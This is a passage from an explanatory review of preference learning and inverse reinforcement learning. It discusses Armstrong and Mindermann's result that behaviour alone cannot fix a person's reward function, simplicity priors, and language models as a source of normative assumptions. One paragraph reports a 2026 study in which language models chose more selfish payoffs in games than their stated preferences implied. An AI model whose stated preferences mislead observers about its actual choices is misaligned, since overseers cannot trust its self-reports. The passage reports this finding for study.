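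Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, a model that treats errors as independent predicted people's moves no better than random guessing. Their model, which treats errors as persistent, did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, even though their model had no human data beforehand and less than three minutes of play to adapt.

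This is good evidence that people repeat their mistakes. But the researchers gave the model the players' preferences, so the experiment didn't test whether the model can infer them. They left that test for later work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that both this model and the one for known biases assume that the person's policy never changes. Neither would fit a player who gradually learned to resist the 6 points.

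### Learning the planner from several tasks

Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's mistakes from data instead of assuming them. They described a person's decision strategy as a *planner*, a function that turns a reward function into a policy, and used a neural network to represent it. The agent then had to learn two things at once, the planner and the reward function. To do this, it needed two assumptions:

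- The person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks.
- Either the agent knows what the person wants in some of those tasks, or the person is close to optimal.

In the sharing game, the agent could offer a solo version in which the player's points are the same but nobody else gets any. If the agent assumes that the player wants points in this version, and the player still keeps, the agent can conclude that keeping is a mistake. A spiteful player would share in the solo version, since keeping would no longer hurt anyone.

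Shah and colleagues simulated 12 people, some rational and others biased or erratic, who moved around small mazes with rewards and penalties. An agent inferred a reward function and then planned perfectly with it. The table shows how much of the possible reward the agent earned and how often it predicted the moves of a perfectly rational person after the walls had changed.

| What the agent assumed | Reward earned, average of all 12 people | Reward earned, rational person | Moves predicted, rational person |
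|---|---|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| The person follows the logit rule | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Same planner, with known rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Same planner, close to optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Same planner, nothing else | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

With only the first assumption, the agent predicted the most moves correctly but learned a worthless reward function. Its planner and reward function only had to match the behaviour in combination, so an error in one could cancel out an error in the other, and moving the walls did not reveal the problem.

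Even the successful versions are not yet practical. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact planner, the reward earned for the rational person rose to 98.1 percent, so the network's approximations had lowered the reward. The people were also simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why the agent needs an assumption about what people want or how well they plan. They write a person's policy as

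π = p(R),

where R is the reward function and p is the planner. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the policy if it produces exactly that policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out a single reward function.

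Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the agent knows the policy perfectly. In the sharing game, the agent would know what the player does after all 15 possible histories, in the solo version, and under every other change to the rules. It could already predict every move, so it would learn nothing from another million games. More consistent play helps an agent learn the policy, but even complete knowledge of the policy does not by itself reveal the player's preferences.

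This is a different problem from the scale ambiguity and the all-zero utility, which arise even when the agent knows how the player decides. More varied observations can reduce some of the ordinary ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that if someone is observed in environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, the inferred rewards are guaranteed to transfer to new environments. But this guarantee requires knowing how the person turns rewards into actions.

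Some researchers have proved that an agent can learn preferences from imperfect people. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows this for people who make separate yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where the preference is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives guarantees for learning from several imperfect people, where the set of possible rewards shrinks as the agent observes more people. These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's because any such guarantee depends on restricting how people can be imperfect. Without that restriction, every reward function would still be possible.

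### Three pairs that always fit

Some compatible pairs are very strange. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three that they call *degenerate*, which an agent can construct for any policy. The tempted player's policy is to keep after every history. The table shows five pairs that all produce these moves: the intended explanation, the three degenerate pairs and the exact opposite of the intended explanation. The last column shows what an agent that wanted to help would try to achieve in each case.

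| Pair | What the player wants | How the player decides | What a helpful agent would aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | As many points as possible | Chooses the better move but undervalues the bonus | Share three times, then Keep (30 points) |
| Indifferent | Nothing (every reward is 0) | Keeps, whatever the rewards are | Anything |
| Greedy | To keep (Keep is worth 1 and Share 0) | Takes the highest immediate reward | No change (24 points) |
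| Anti-greedy | Not to keep (Keep is worth −1 and Share 0) | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Share every time (28 points) |
| Reversed | As few points as possible | Chooses the worse move but undervalues the bonus | Keep three times, then Share (22 points) |

Under the greedy pair, everything the player does is exactly what the player wants, while under the anti-greedy pair, it is all a mistake. The two pairs lead to opposite advice, and no further move by the player could show which is right.

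No policy works reasonably well for every reward function, so an agent can't avoid the problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data and prefer the simplest one. Nobody would normally believe that the tempted player wants to lose points and is terrible at it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask whether a preference for simple explanations would eliminate the degenerate pairs. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. Their argument has three steps:

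1. A program that describes any compatible pair can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. This needs only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program that describes the policy needs only a few extra lines to describe a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then picks the highest reward.
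3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any compatible pair can be.

Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how much of each choice is a mistake. In one experiment they mention, an irrelevant number (the last digits of a person's social security number) changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy specifies what someone will pay, but a reasonable explanation also has to specify what the chocolate is really worth to them, and do the same for every other bias in every other situation.

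Even a small difference in complexity could have a large effect, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every additional bit in its program. If the reasonable pair needed 100 more bits than the greedy one, it would start with about 10³⁰ times less weight. No observation could change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same moves.

### How strong the argument is

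The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Such a language would defeat the argument, but its designer would already have to know which pair is reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this problem and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as picking the largest number or adding a minus sign take little space. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

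The claim that reasonable explanations are more complex is harder to defend. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Their evidence is that judgements about rationality vary between cultures and individuals, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from mistakes. The claim may well be false for some players. The shortest description of a chess program's moves is probably the program itself, which scores positions and searches for high scores, so the reasonable pair could be about as simple as the policy. Even if the same were true of people, the degenerate and reversed pairs would still be nearly as simple, so simplicity alone would give the agent no good reason to choose the reasonable pair.

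Other definitions of simplicity don't seem to help either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still allows the indifferent pair, which takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring only a simple planner allows the greedy pair, and requiring only a simple reward function allows the indifferent one. If the planner and reward function must be about equally complex, a pair can still match the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

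It is also unclear what makes an explanation reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann call an explanation reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality, but they can't define this precisely, and they note that a precise definition would probably solve the problem. Since people disagree about what is rational, the same behaviour may have several reasonable explanations. This makes the argument less exact but hardly makes the agent's task easier.

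In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest a better rule than simplicity. An agent could assume that people are *resource-rational*, meaning that they make good use of limited time and computing power. It would then expect mistakes that save effort, such as following a habit, and give more weight to choices people had thought about for longer. This would make anti-greedy and reversed planners very unlikely. The approach seems promising, but it assumes that people are trying to do well, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say the agent needs. Their term is *normative assumptions*, because such assumptions concern what counts as a goal or a mistake and can't come from observation alone.

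The argument also covers only what an agent can learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has an excellent poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she was estimating probabilities from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but somebody would still have to interpret the variables. A computer agent playing against a person observes only the moves.

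### Kasparov and the child

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has questioned whether Armstrong and Mindermann's result matters in practice. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and by their argument his moves fit the theory that he was trying to lose and failed, which Russell considers ridiculous.

Armstrong agrees about Kasparov but gives a counterexample in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*. When he played chess against his young daughter, he sometimes tried to lose, without making it too obvious, to give her confidence. Sometimes he failed because she didn't see the trick he had left for her. In those games, the explanation that sounds absurd for Kasparov was true. Kasparov was playing in public for a $700,000 prize, and anyone who knows what that means will assume that he wanted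 to win. If he played his daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, most people would assume he had a different goal. The moves could be the same in both games, so an agent has to learn the stakes from something other than the moves.

Russell's objection does show that the necessary assumption can be weak. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, assuming that people were close to optimal raised the agent's score from 2.6 to 86.4 percent. In most games with a clear prize, assuming that players usually want to win will probably work just as well. But that assumption would mislead an agent that watched Armstrong win a game he was trying to lose, or the father play draughts with his daughter.

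### Assumptions from language models

People regularly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some normative assumptions. Armstrong later proposed that language models could supply these assumptions to a computer agent, since the texts used to train the models contain many of them.

He tried this with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. When told that Kasparov had made a poor queen move against Deep Blue for a $700,000 prize, the model answered that he definitely wanted to win. When told that Kasparov had made the same move against his young daughter, "who he was trying to encourage to play chess", it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment. Both answers are sensible, but the second prompt nearly stated Kasparov's goal. A reader who repeated the test got similar answers from a version of the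 model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, while the original version gave creative but unhelpful ones. So the assumptions a model supplies may depend on whose feedback its developers used, as well as on its training texts.

More recent tests measure how well language models infer goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with a method that works backwards from actions to goals. The combined system was more accurate than the other text-based models in 300 scenarios of someone searching for objects in an apartment, particularly when the person's beliefs had changed during the search.

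Language models working alone have had mixed results. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) simulated a robot that had to work out what a person wanted without a list of possible goals. Small language models ranked the right goal first 56 percent of the time and in their top three 87 percent, but they made about 13 mistakes per interaction. A larger model with a more structured method did better. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), models rated the possible goals of someone stacking blocks. When the first action was consistent with every goal, one model sensibly rated them all equally.

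These tests mostly involve people who act sensibly towards a goal, and such behaviour is easier to recognise than a repeated mistake. The tempted player would be a harder case, because the agent would have to decide whether keeping reflects weakness or a preference. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to help a robot work out which reward function a person has in mind, but it still relies on a separate assumption that the person follows the logit rule. It also warns that language is too ambiguous to reveal someone's intentions reliably by itself.

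Better language models will probably make better guesses about what people want. Those of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-3 and should have little trouble with Armstrong's two chess games. But the agent still has to give the model the relevant context, and a record of moves in the sharing game doesn't show whether the player sighed after pressing Keep, promised to share beforehand, or was playing against a friend. Armstrong adds that a model may discuss "human flourishing" fluently without using the phrase in the sense people do. An agent that acted on the model's words could pursue the wrong thing.

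### From preferences in a game to values

Even if an agent correctly inferred a player's preferences in a game, it might still know little about what the player values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons when they have to choose. Neither a preference nor a utility function records those reasons.

Suppose three players of the sharing game all have *w* = 1. One thinks sharing is fair, one wants the other player to like them, and one enjoys a high total score. They make the same choices in this game, but if the game became anonymous, the player who wants to be liked might stop sharing. If the scores became more unequal but the total rose, the player who cares about fairness might object, while the one who likes high totals would be pleased. The agent's estimate of *w* was correct, but it doesn't show which of these players the agent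 has met.

A game can also force people to express a preference they don't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where one risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Someone may be unable to say that either is better, or that they are equally good. Similarly, a player may not have settled how to weigh a friend's points against their own. But the sharing game offers only Keep and Share, so the agent will record a preference whichever button the player presses.

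Some values don't fit a step-by-step reward function. A player might share in round 4 because of a promise made before the game. The reward for sharing then depends on an earlier event, so an agent that describes each round only by its points can't represent the reason and would instead infer that the player is generous.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example, in language models rather than people, of preferences that did not carry over from one setting to another. The researchers estimated each model's preferences from its answers to questions and used them to predict its choices in the last round of several games, with no later rounds to plan for. In every game, all the models earned more for themselves than their answers had suggested. In one game, two models' answers implied fairly balanced results, but their choices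 gave them high payoffs and their partners low ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that a reward function can work well for a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other. By that standard, *w* may be all that an agent needs to play the sharing game well. But they object to using preferences from one context as a guide to what someone wants in the rest of their life. They propose that a general assistant follow standards suited to its role instead of trying to satisfy one person's inferred preferences.

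De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about generalising from what an agent observes. People can never demonstrate most of what they care about. For example, almost everyone would object to a scorpion in their bedroom, and although few have had the chance to show it, anyone can predict it from other things people value, such as their health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that an agent should learn how a person's values depend on each other. The value of an outcome is what it is worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose someone values avoiding the flu at 100 and believes that a vaccination lowers their risk from 20 to 5 percent. If they don't value the vaccination for its own sake, it is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to them. An agent that knew only that they had been vaccinated might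 infer that they enjoy vaccinations.

This could help an agent infer many unobserved choices from a few observed ones, but the agent has to know what the person believes and which values are basic. It also has to decide what to do when those beliefs are false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an agent should help someone smoke if they wrongly believe that smoking is almost harmless, and leaves the question open. The tempted player raises a similar question even without a false belief. The player wants to share when asked one round in advance, but wants to keep when the round arrives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look to what the player would choose after more thought, which favours sharing. But that is a judgement about which wish should count, and the agent can't get it from the player's moves.
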